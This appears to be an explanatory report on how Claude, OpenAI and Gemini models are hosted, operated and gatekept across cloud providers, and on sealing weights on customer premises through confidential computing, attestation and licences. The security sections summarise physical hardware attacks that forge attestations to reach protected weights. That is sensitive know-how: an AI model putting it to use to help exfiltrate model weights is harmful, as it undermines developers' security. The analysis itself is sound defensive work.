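Everyone else only sends requests. This is by far the largest group, and it includes nearly all the companies that buy Claude or GPT through a cloud. Its size is uncertain because one account can serve many users. The mathematics chatbot built on GPT-3 would count once in OpenAI's records, however many pupils used it. The revenue figures show that a large part of this group now reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but those customers have no more access to the weights than someone who signs up with Anthropic directly.

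## Who operates Claude and OpenAI's models on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds?

The company that bills a cloud customer for Claude or GPT is not always the one that runs the model. Amazon sells Claude in two ways, one where Amazon runs the model and one where Anthropic does. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, but Anthropic runs the Claude models that Microsoft sells. The companies publish these arrangements, but the details are scattered across product documentation that changes often.

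Each service involves four roles. The hardware owner is usually the cloud company. The operator installs the model on that hardware and keeps it running. The data processor, as data protection law calls it, handles data on someone else's behalf. In practice, it is the company whose contract covers customers' prompts and the model's answers. The gatekeeper decides which customers may use the model.

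### Amazon

Amazon hosts and operates Claude in Amazon Bedrock. The customer's software signs a request with Amazon credentials and sends it to Bedrock, where Amazon's machines run the model and return the answer. The customer needs no account with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff have no access to the inference infrastructure. Amazon's terms govern the data, and Amazon is the only data processor.

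Anthropic calls this "zero operator access". The phrase is confusing because Amazon is the operator here, and OpenAI's guide to Bedrock explains it differently. There it means that Amazon's staff have no technical means of signing in to the computers behind Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two entry points, or of reading customer data on them. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic's is about the developer's access and OpenAI's is about access by Amazon's employees. Amazon operates both entry points, but OpenAI describes the restriction on Amazon's employees only for Mantle, so a customer who wants it should check which entry point its model uses. Bedrock offers Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship, only through the older one, Bedrock Runtime.

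Anthropic runs the model in Claude Platform on AWS, although the customer signs up in Amazon's console, logs in with Amazon credentials and pays through Amazon's bill. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a request first reaches a gateway at Amazon, which obtains a signed token identifying the customer and forwards the request to Anthropic. Anthropic's service then computes the answer. The response carries two reference numbers, one for enquiries to Amazon and one for enquiries to Anthropic. Anthropic is the data processor for prompts and outputs, and Amazon processes only billing and identity information. Amazon's permission system lists the service as "aws-external-anthropic".

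The hardware's location depends on the age of the customer's workspace, which holds its files, settings and usage records. For workspaces created since midnight UTC on 18 September 2026, Anthropic uses Amazon's infrastructure to process requests, run the model and store content. For older workspaces, it might do any of this outside Amazon's cloud. Customers can keep inference in the United States by setting an option on each request, which raises the price by 10 percent.

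Amazon's documentation does not quite match. AWS describes both companies as independent data processors and warns that inference may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud". This wording is probably older than the September change, but a customer's lawyers could reasonably ask which version applies.

Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need Amazon to be the sole data processor, and to those bound by certain American rules, such as the health privacy law HIPAA or FedRAMP High, a security standard for cloud services that the US government uses. The main advantage of Claude Platform on AWS is that new models and features usually arrive there on the day Anthropic launches them, while Bedrock follows Amazon's schedule. Bedrock's newer entry point lacks several features, including file uploads, Anthropic's hosted code execution and its managed agents. These features need more than the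 model. Running code, for example, requires separate isolated machines, which a partner that runs the service itself would presumably have to build and run. Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS draw on separate pools of computing capacity, so a customer can use one as a backup for the other.

OpenAI's models on Bedrock are partner-operated. Amazon runs them on infrastructure it manages and controls access, regions, routing and billing. The selection is fairly current and includes GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. OpenAI lists features that its own API has but Bedrock lacks, including WebSocket connections, image generation and steering the model mid-turn. Amazon does not share the content of requests or answers with OpenAI under the two retention settings OpenAI names, "default" and "none". Some models have their own retention requirements, and OpenAI refers customers to Amazon for those.

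### Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment. It classes them as "Azure Direct Models" and states that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT or the OpenAI API. OpenAI cannot see the customer's prompts, the model's outputs or any data the customer uploads to train its own version of a model. If Microsoft's abuse monitoring requires human review, Microsoft employees do it.

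Claude appears in the same catalogue, Microsoft Foundry, but Anthropic operates it. Customers choose between two routes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* labels "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic runs the service on Microsoft's infrastructure in the first and on its own in the second. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the inference, processes the data and provides the service guarantee on Azure hardware too. Microsoft supplies the machines, the sign-in and the tools for managing access, and it handles billing.

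The Anthropic-hosted route came first, as a preview. The Azure-hosted route became generally available in mid-2026 with two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It now covers seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry, all from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. Foundry customers who want Fable 5.2 must therefore use the Anthropic-hosted route, where data may leave Azure (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Since Anthropic rents most of its computing, including from Amazon and Google, a request made through a Microsoft account could be processed in an Amazon or Google data center.

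On the Azure-hosted route, Anthropic stores retained prompts and outputs on Azure, but keeps operational data, such as usage figures and its safety classifiers' scores for requests, on its own systems elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* recommends the Azure route to customers who care about running inside Azure, and the Anthropic route to those who need every feature or a model that has not reached Azure.

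This arrangement drew complaints in Europe. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, from July 2026, collected complaints that Claude on Foundry had a US data zone but no European one. Customers could get a European address by creating a resource in Sweden, but the only deployment type available there allowed processing anywhere. One consultant on Reddit wrote that a large Dutch bank refused to use Claude through Foundry for this reason. Gregor Beuster, an engineer commenting on LinkedIn, expected Anthropic's role as operator to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise", and added that companies approved OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily because Microsoft runs them. These are a few social media comments and not a survey, but Anthropic's current documentation still lists only global and US processing for Claude on Foundry.

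InfoQ also mentions the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This is a weaker objection, because the law applies to Microsoft, Amazon and Google as much as to Anthropic. A European bank would not avoid it by choosing GPT on Azure over Claude on Foundry.

European customers can keep Claude's inference in Europe, but mainly through services that a partner operates. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google runs both let customers restrict routing to the European Union. Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, offers only US or global inference. Customers who want both European processing and Anthropic as operator may therefore have no option, unless the newest service on Google's cloud provides one.

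### Google

Google operates the service that used to be Claude on Vertex AI. Google has replaced Vertex AI with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* gives the service's current name. Google bills for the service and sets its quotas and the dates on which old models retire. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* names Google as the data processor. The arrangement is largely the same as Claude in Bedrock, and it lacks many of the same extras, such as file uploads and code execution.

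On 23 October 2026 Google put a second version on general sale, called "Anthropic managed". *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) describes it as direct access to Anthropic's platform, in contrast to the "in-boundary" version that Google manages. The model runs on Google's infrastructure, and customers sign in with their Google Cloud accounts and pay Google. 金融界's *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news summary, names Anthropic as the data processor. The summary is weak evidence by itself, but it fits how Anthropic works on the other two clouds and Google Cloud's comparison of the two versions, which lists data processing inside Google's boundary as a feature of the Google-managed version only.

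Anthropic now operates a version of Claude on all three clouds. This gives customers new models and features sooner. Anthropic also regains some of what it gives up when a partner runs the model, because it handles the requests and sets the limits itself. The cloud company still collects the money and can count the sale towards the customer's spending commitment.

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models and its coding agent, Codex, were also coming to Google's cloud catalogue. Google opened an invitation-only test with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that participants may use the models for development and internal testing but not in finished products. It is not yet clear who operates the inference. OpenAI promises Google's infrastructure and data governance, which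 suggests that Google runs it. But the companies sell the models through Google Cloud Marketplace, and when Claude is sold through a marketplace on the other clouds, Anthropic usually operates it.

Running a model requires a working copy of its weights, so Amazon and Google must each have a copy for Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft must each have one for OpenAI's models. Microsoft's machines also hold Claude's weights in the Azure-hosted route, although Anthropic runs the software there. A company can have a working copy on its systems that its employees cannot freely open, as with Amazon's lock-out on Mantle.

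### Who decides which customers may use a model

The clouds' documentation on access control mostly covers tools that the customer's own administrators use to decide which employees or programs may call a model. Whether a company may become a customer is a separate decision, usually made by the operator.

Amazon sets the criteria for access to Claude on Bedrock separately for each model. Six models, including Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, are open to every Bedrock customer. For others, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic tells customers to look up the criteria in Amazon's console. OpenAI says that Amazon also manages access to OpenAI's models. A developer that lets a cloud provider run its model thus seems to hand over most of the daily decisions about customers.

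Anthropic keeps more control over Claude Mythos, a line of models that it offers only to customers it selects. The first version, Mythos Preview, reached Bedrock in 2026 by invitation, through an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, the customer needed a dedicated Amazon account. An Anthropic sales representative sent the account's number to Amazon, and Amazon's staff added it to a list of permitted accounts, typically within a day. Gerstenhaber's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) announced the same model on Google's cloud in April for "a select group" of customers.

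Bedrock lists the later Mythos 5 and 5.1 as "verification required". Amazon formally sets the criteria for these as well, but Anthropic probably has a say, given how tightly it restricted the first version. On Foundry, Mythos is available only through the Anthropic-hosted route, so Anthropic can check each request itself. Customers there also have to sign in with a Microsoft Entra identity rather than an API key, which can be copied like a password.

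Limits on volume are another form of control. A Bedrock customer can send Claude 2 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) per minute by default, and can ask for up to 5 million without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic apparently has to approve anything higher, which would give it a say over the heaviest users of a service it does not run. Google sets the quotas on its own managed service, while Anthropic sets them on Claude Platform on AWS and starts new customers on its lowest tier, with a monthly spending cap. Two of the people InfoQ quoted in July said they had to request capacity for Claude on Microsoft's cloud through a form and hope for approval, although the service was officially on general sale.

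Customers have limited control over where their requests are processed. Bedrock's newer entry point offers Claude in 27 of Amazon's regions, but ten of them, including São Paulo, Mumbai and Cape Town, offer only global routing, under which any available region may process the request. Seven regions, two in the European Union, can process requests without sending them elsewhere. Google's managed service can keep only Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models in a single region, so users of newer models must choose processing across the United States, across the European Union or worldwide. Amazon and Google both charge 10 percent more to keep processing within a region. OpenAI warns its customers on Bedrock that an Amazon region does not count as one of OpenAI's data residency locations, and advises them to check where their requests may go.

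None of this prevents a customer in one country from calling a model in another. Developers have separate rules for that. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it excludes. It has the best chance of enforcing the ban on the services it operates. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS must accept Anthropic's usage policy and give their organisation's name, type, country and intended use. But a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can truthfully give Singapore as its country, so somebody still has to find out who owns it.

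On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the customer's account is with the cloud company. That company holds the billing details and other information needed to start an ownership check, and Anthropic depends on it to carry one out. The hosting contracts do not appear to be public, so it is hard to establish how far the clouds have promised to do this. A host does not necessarily follow the developer's policy. For example, when OpenAI blocked API use from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that nothing had changed for its Azure OpenAI customers there.

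The table shows the arrangement for each service in autumn 2026. "Gatekeeper" means the company that decides whether ordinary customers get access, and the entries in that column are less certain than the others.

| Service | Hardware | Operator | Data processor | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, model by model; Anthropic for the largest quotas |
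| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon; possibly others for workspaces created before 18 September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon for billing and identity | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, with Microsoft controlling capacity |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic's suppliers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |
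| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google | Google; Mythos only for selected customers |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic, on thin evidence | Probably Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| OpenAI's models on Google Cloud (preview) | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Google, by invitation |

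## How can a model run on a customer's machine while its weights stay hidden?

A sealed deployment, such as Gemini on a customer's own machine, relies on confidential computing and attestation. The chips decrypt the weights only inside protected memory, and the developer sends the key only after attestation verifies what software the machine is running. This works well against an administrator who tries to copy the weights with ordinary tools, but less well against someone who can open the machine and tamper with the hardware, as a customer can when the machine is in its own server room.

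### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network, but not while a program is using it. Inference consists mostly of multiplying the weights by other numbers, and the chips need the unencrypted values to do that. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at the scale of AI. On a normal server, the weights are therefore unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and anyone with full administrator rights can copy them.

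Confidential computing hardware sets aside a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware also switches off debugging tools inside that area, since someone could use them to watch the program at work. On AI servers the protected area usually contains a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer inside the physical one. The physical machine and the software that manages it are the "host". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a guide to the chipmaker's own version, follow roughly the same sequence:

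1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its systems. It keeps the key in a separate key service. The encrypted file can then sit on an ordinary disk at the customer's site.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine from a software image that the developer has approved. The image contains the programs that load and run the model, but no secrets, because anyone could take the image apart and find them.
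3. The hardware computes fingerprints of the software that has started. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anybody alters the software. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a key of its own, and the signed statement is the attestation. It also contains a temporary public key that the virtual machine has just generated.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host passes these messages along, but only the virtual machine can open the reply.
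5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the graphics processor (GPU) over an encrypted channel. The GPU keeps them in protected memory of its own.

If an engineer at the customer edits the loading program to also write the weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes. The key service then does not send the key, and the engineer has only an encrypted file. The engineer also cannot read the weights from memory as an administrator while the model is running, because the processor blocks the host from reading the protected part.

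The GPU is the harder part to protect, since large models do most of their computing there. NVIDIA's H100 and later data centre GPUs have confidential computing built in. A designer can attach an older or simpler accelerator to a protected area on the main processor, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach "not airtight". Their paper also doesn't cover the security of the links between GPUs, although a large model has to be spread over several.

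Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. An approved program with a bug still passes the check. Somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it. The cleanest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and compares the results. If only one party builds the program, the others have to trust that party.

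### Who has to trust whom

The table summarizes NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which sets out what each party in such a system controls and what it must never obtain.

| Party | What it controls | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, the software image and the rules for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Who may use the model and what the service stores | Readable weights or the keys to them |
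| Platform operator | The physical machine, its network and its power | Readable weights, keys or the contents of protected memory |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Start-up code, attestation tools and patches | Keys to the model, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | The program through which people use the model | Readable weights or keys |
| Key-release authority | The list of approved fingerprints and the key store | Administrator rights on the machine, by default |
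| End user | Prompts and files | The model's internals or administrator rights |

These seven roles can belong to separate parties, but a company that runs Gemini on its own premises is the data owner and the platform operator, and often the application developer too. Google is the model developer, supplies much of the software and presumably controls the release of the key. This leaves fewer outsiders who could notice if something goes wrong.

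This protection stops the customer from reading Google's weights, but it does not by itself stop Google's software from copying the customer's prompts. NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the model provider among the threats that confidential computing does not cover, and suggests that customers with sensitive data may still want source code reviews or outside audits. A customer can also restrict which outside addresses the machine may contact. An air gap removes the problem because the software has no route out.

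NVIDIA does not try to stop the operator from interrupting the service either. Whoever runs the building can always switch the machine off or disconnect it. The customer then loses access to the model, but the interruption reveals nothing about the weights.

### Google's connected version

Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises under the name Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in connected and air-gapped versions. The connected version is easier to describe because Google publishes its documentation.

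A deployment consists of one Dell XE9680 server built to Google's exact specification, and the software does not run on any other configuration. The server has two 64-core Intel processors, 2 terabytes of main memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Six 15.36-terabyte drives, about 92 terabytes in total, hold data for the protected virtual machines. Each GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, or about 1.1 terabytes across all eight. The model has to fit in this memory along with the working data of every conversation in progress. At one byte per weight, there is room for a model of somewhat under a trillion weights. Google does not publish the size of its Gemini models.

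The customer buys and installs the server before ordering Gemini, then gives Google the machine's service tags and other hardware identification. It must also subscribe to an Intel service that supplies certificates for checking attestations, and give Google the access keys. A Google technician then visits to install and configure the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer maintains the hardware while Google manages the software. The customer's programs send prompts to an address on the local network, much as they would to an ordinary API, and the data stays on the premises.

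The machine needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking the attestation, which Google Cloud describes as a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. The model therefore stops working about half an hour after a customer cuts the cable or the internet fails, so a factory or hospital that depends on it needs a reliable connection even though its data never leaves the building.

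Besides the heartbeat, the connection carries performance measurements. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) mention that Google's Cloud Monitoring service captures these from the machines. They also mention that a customer's service account keys, which its programs need to sign in to the model, expire after 14 days. In these respects, the connected version is much like an ordinary API whose server is in the customer's building.

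In late June 2026, Google's documentation listed only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the faster and cheaper line of Gemini models. The "128k" in its full name presumably refers to the context window, which would make the window about an eighth of the million tokens Google mentioned when it first announced Gemini on customers' premises. Sambi (2026) had written in April, in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, that the latest Flash models were available in preview to connected customers on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, but the June documentation covered neither those models nor those GPUs. When Google updated its overview on 29 July, it listed no models, so a buyer would have to ask which version it would get.

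Some customers care more about getting results quickly than about keeping their data secret. Sambi quotes the head of Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, who says that running Gemini locally avoids the delay of sending factory sensor data to a cloud for analysis. A customer like that may not mind a permanent link to Google, but an intelligence agency would.

### The air-gapped version

The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies but has no link to Google. Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google says it cannot shut such a system down remotely, according to Tarre (2026) in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) named three Singaporean government bodies, Liquid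 C2 and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters of the on-premises versions.

The models here are newer than those in the connected documentation, but older than Google's current flagship, Gemini 4. SiliconANGLE reported that the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro at launch in August 2025. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on the air-gapped version by the end of October 2026, along with servers built on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips.

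Without a connection, the machine cannot ask Google for the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for a key service, and an air gap rules out two of them:

- In the cloud company's own key service. This is the most convenient choice, but someone who takes over the right administrator account can change one rule and decrypt the weights.
- On a separate machine that belongs to the developer. The developer then does not depend on the cloud company, but it has to build a secure key service and protect the connection to it.
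- Inside the protected area, next to the model. The key never leaves, and no outside connection is necessary. This is difficult to build, because some protected areas lose everything they hold when they restart.

An air-gapped machine cannot use the first two after installation, so something inside the customer's perimeter must check the attestation and release the key. It could be a service inside the protected area or a tamper-resistant device that Google delivers with the racks. Google does not appear to have published which method it uses. It supplies the hardware for this version but not for the connected one, and this may be part of the method, since Google can prepare the machines before delivery.

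Approvals can also go out of date on an isolated machine. If Google discovers a flaw in an old version of its software, it needs to stop approving that version, or an attacker could deliberately start it, receive the key and use the flaw to get at the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a protected area). Google can stop the approval immediately on a connected machine, but an isolated one will presumably keep accepting the old version until somebody arrives with an update. The same is true if Intel or NVIDIA stops trusting one of its own chips or keys.

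Google has published just as little about the licence. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a single licence per server at a predictable price. A flat fee suits an isolated machine because Google cannot see how much the customer uses it or for what. Google could build an expiry date into the software, or rely on the contract and collect its hardware when the contract ends. Either would be consistent with its statement that it cannot stop the system remotely.

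Google is planning a third arrangement that falls between these two. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language article from November, reports that Google wants to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate for customers subject to strict European data rules. The partner can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can refuse Google's updates. Google has not given a date, and new deployments in countries such as France would still need regulatory approval.

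Google Cloud Dedicated also lets customers or partners keep encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. These keys protect the customer's data from Google. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Google will also hand over the key to the weights, which protects Google from the customer.

| Version | Where it runs | How long it can run without Google | Known Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
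| Connected | The customer's own certified server | 30 minutes | 2.5 Flash in June 2026; newer Flash models in preview |
| Air-gapped | Google-supplied hardware at the customer's site | No limit | 3.5 Flash, since October 2026 |
| Google Cloud Dedicated (planned) | A cloud that a local partner operates | 12 months | None yet |

### Cirrascale's appliance

Cirrascale, a small cloud company in San Diego, began offering Gemini on a single server in April 2026, either in its own data centres or on customers' premises. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory and disappears when the power goes off. He also said that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, and that the model is "full blown Gemini" and "completely outside of Google".

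The hardware belongs to someone other than Google, as it does in Google's connected version, where customers own the servers. The software is still Google's. Cirrascale's press release (2026) describes the product as Gemini delivered through Google Distributed Cloud. VentureBeat describes the appliance as a Google-certified Dell machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing, which also closely matches the connected version. The appliance does not use Google's own AI chips (Network World, 2026). Driggers said that a private installation on those chips would have to be far larger.

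According to Google's documentation, a connected machine stops after half an hour offline, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the appliance can run fully disconnected. Cirrascale's press release mentions both connected and air-gapped deployments, so the disconnected appliance probably uses the air-gapped version's software or a variant of it.

Ordinary computer memory loses its contents without power, so a power cut would erase the readable copy of the weights from any machine. An encrypted copy may remain on the drives. In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine loads the encrypted weights from storage or over a network, and Google's certified server has plenty of storage for them. An isolated machine needs a local copy to restart after a power cut, unless a technician brings one each time. An encrypted copy on a disk is not a security failure, but someone could copy it and keep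 it in the hope of getting the key later.

Driggers also said that the machine shuts down when tampered with, records the tampering, and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This would make an attack riskier for the customer, because suddenly having to return a server would invite questions. But this protection works only for tampering that the machine can detect, and Driggers did not explain what that includes.

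The appliance can connect briefly to Google over a private line to load a new model. If a customer allows no connection, Cirrascale erases and removes the server and delivers another with the new model installed. Replacing the server for each new model is expensive, which may partly explain why these customers tend to run older models.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to sell a sealed version of its models for customers' premises. OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos is a special arrangement with a government laboratory. When VentureBeat asked about Microsoft's on-premises products with OpenAI models, Driggers said they were "a lot different" because Cirrascale deploys the actual model outside the developer's cloud. This is weak evidence because he was describing a competitor's product. He also predicted that other developers would soon follow Google. Anthropic has at least considered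 the idea, since its paper with Pattern Labs lists deploying a model on customers' premises without sharing it with them as a use of confidential computing.

### How strong is the seal?

The software side seems to work. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security company CENSUS reports testing protected virtual machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google's cloud. The basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but CENSUS found weaknesses around them. Customers could check the fingerprint of some of the start-up firmware but not read its source code, so they could confirm that it had not changed but not what it did. Keys that the virtual machine stored itself could not be revoked. Some checks relied on the vendors' online services, which an air-gapped customer could not reach. Customers cannot touch the hardware in Google's data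 centres, so these results show little about a server on the customer's own premises.

NVIDIA's system is not meant to protect against a malicious image, bugs in the software that runs the model, an application that records prompts, or a corrupt or hacked administrator of the attestation or key service. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of memory access. Most of these threats apply equally in a developer's own data centre, but physical attacks are easier on a customer's premises because the customer doesn't have to get past a data centre's guards.

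Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the dangers into those already present in the chips and their software and those that a careless design adds. The first group includes flaws in the hardware's isolation, parts altered before delivery, and theft of the keys that sign attestations. The second includes rules that release the decryption key too readily, a protected area left in debugging mode, and a hacked build system that inserts malicious code into the approved software. A developer can reduce the second group through careful work and outside reviews, but it has much less control over flaws in the chips it buys from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

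In autumn 2025, academic researchers demonstrated several attacks on such chips, all of which required physical access to the machine. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used equipment costing about $50 to read protected data on Intel processors and defeat attestation on AMD's. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University followed with WireTap and then TEE.fail, which each cost less than $1,000 and recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type in Google's certified server. TEE.fail also showed that the stolen keys undermined the guarantees of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

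These results matter for the weights because the key service relies on the signature. With a stolen signing key, an attacker could forge a statement that a machine is running the approved software, and its signature would pass the key service's check. The researchers did not steal a commercial AI model, and doing so would take more than a forged signature. Google, for example, knows the identity of each connected machine and might release keys only to machines on its list. That would stop an attacker who uses another computer, but perhaps not a customer who attacks the registered server.

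Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the protection to stop physical attacks of this kind, and did not promise to fix existing chips. This is a reasonable position for chips in a guarded cloud data centre, where the main worry is a hacker or a dishonest administrator working over the network. It is less reassuring for a sealed copy of a model on a customer's machine, because the customer has physical access to the chip and is one of the parties the seal is meant to keep out.

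Besides relying on the chips, the developer can choose its customers, use locked or tamper-detecting cases, inspect returned machines, and write penalties into the contract. The heartbeat on connected machines also gives Google regular evidence about each one, although an attack on the hardware might leave the software's fingerprints unchanged. These measures probably deter a bank, which has little use for stolen weights and a lot to lose if it is caught. They would do less against a foreign intelligence service that bought a machine through a front company or infiltrated a legitimate customer.

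A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The top two are for models whose theft by a capable state would be dangerous. They require hardware protection that also withstands physical attacks, and an encryption key that never leaves the protected area. NVIDIA does not claim protection against physical attacks, so a GPU server on a customer's premises would not reach those levels by relying on the chips alone.

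Each new site adds some risk to the whole model, because every customer of the same Gemini version presumably has the same weights. An attacker needs to succeed at only one site, and Google cannot get the weights back afterwards. A developer can give each machine its own encryption key, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic more or less recommend when they warn against using one key for too many copies. This limits the damage from a stolen key but not from stolen weights. The added risk is a reason to put older or smaller models on customers' premises. Google has roughly done this so far with Gemini Flash, though it may have done so because of cost and memory rather than security.

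## What happens when a customer is given the weights?

In licensed self-hosting, the developer relies on a contract instead of the sealed machine's encryption and attestation. The customer's engineers can copy the weights file or retrain the model with ordinary tools. If an engineer breaches the contract by passing the file on, the developer can only demand that the customer destroy the copies, or go to court.

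None of the three leading American developers seems to offer this as a general product. Mistral does, and it publishes its terms.

### Mistral Medium 3

Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025 and kept the weights closed. According to The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise*, the company said the model reached more than 90 percent of the performance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, then one of Anthropic's best models, at a much lower price. Anyone could use it through Mistral's API, and business customers could also install it on their own servers with at least four GPUs. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, found the self-hosting option more interesting than the price because developers rarely let customers host a proprietary model themselves.

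A customer's programs send requests to a server in the customer's own building, and the prompts stay there. Google's connected machines shut down after half an hour without contact. Mistral mentions no such check in its terms, so a self-hosted copy would presumably keep running if the customer lost its connection or if Mistral went out of business.

Mistral has commercial reasons to give customers its weights. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company sells itself as Europe's sovereign alternative to American AI, and that its customers include Airbus, BMW and the French electricity company EDF. Companies like these may care more about keeping documents in-house than about having the strongest model. Mistral also risks less from theft than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because a thief could download an open model of roughly similar quality for free.

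### What the contracts require

Mistral has one set of terms for customers who buy from it directly and run the model on their own infrastructure. The current version took effect on 25 March (Mistral, 2026). Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in effect since 28 May, apply to customers who buy through a cloud company or a reseller.

| Subject | Direct customers (March) | Customers of clouds and resellers (May) |
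|---|---|---|
| Copying | Mistral can order the customer to destroy unauthorised copies | Customers must keep the weights confidential and may not distribute the model as a standalone product without written consent |
| Reports | A count every quarter, if the licence limits the number of seats, pages or machines | None |
| Audit | Once a year at most, with ten business days' notice, by Mistral or an auditor it chooses | Once a year at most, with 30 business days' notice, by an independent auditor; only for reseller customers using their own infrastructure |
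| Leaks | Customer must notify Mistral immediately and take reasonable steps at its own expense | Customer must notify Mistral immediately |
| End of the licence | Mistral can still audit for one year | Customer must destroy all copies and certify this within seven days; Mistral can still audit reseller customers for one year |

The March terms do not include a general ban on copying, though the main contract they supplement presumably does. The May terms are more explicit, requiring a customer with access to the weights to protect them at least as carefully as its own secrets of similar sensitivity. Nothing limits the customer's liability for breaking the licence or the confidentiality rules, so a leak could cost it far more than it paid for the model.

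The quarterly reports show Mistral how much customers use the model but not what they use it for. In an audit, the customer must also give the auditors access to its premises and computers. If they find unauthorised use, Mistral can charge the fees it should have received or order the customer to destroy the copies. A company might sign much the same terms for accounting software. They are better suited to catching a customer that has given too many employees access to the model than to catching a thief. Ten business days is enough time to hide a disk, and an auditor is unlikely to find a copy that somebody has taken home.

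To help trace leaks, Mistral adds a watermark to each copy of the weights that it gives to customers. It does not explain how. One possible method is to make tiny changes to the weights that differ for each customer and do not noticeably affect the answers. Mistral says the watermark lets it trace a copy but not access or use it.

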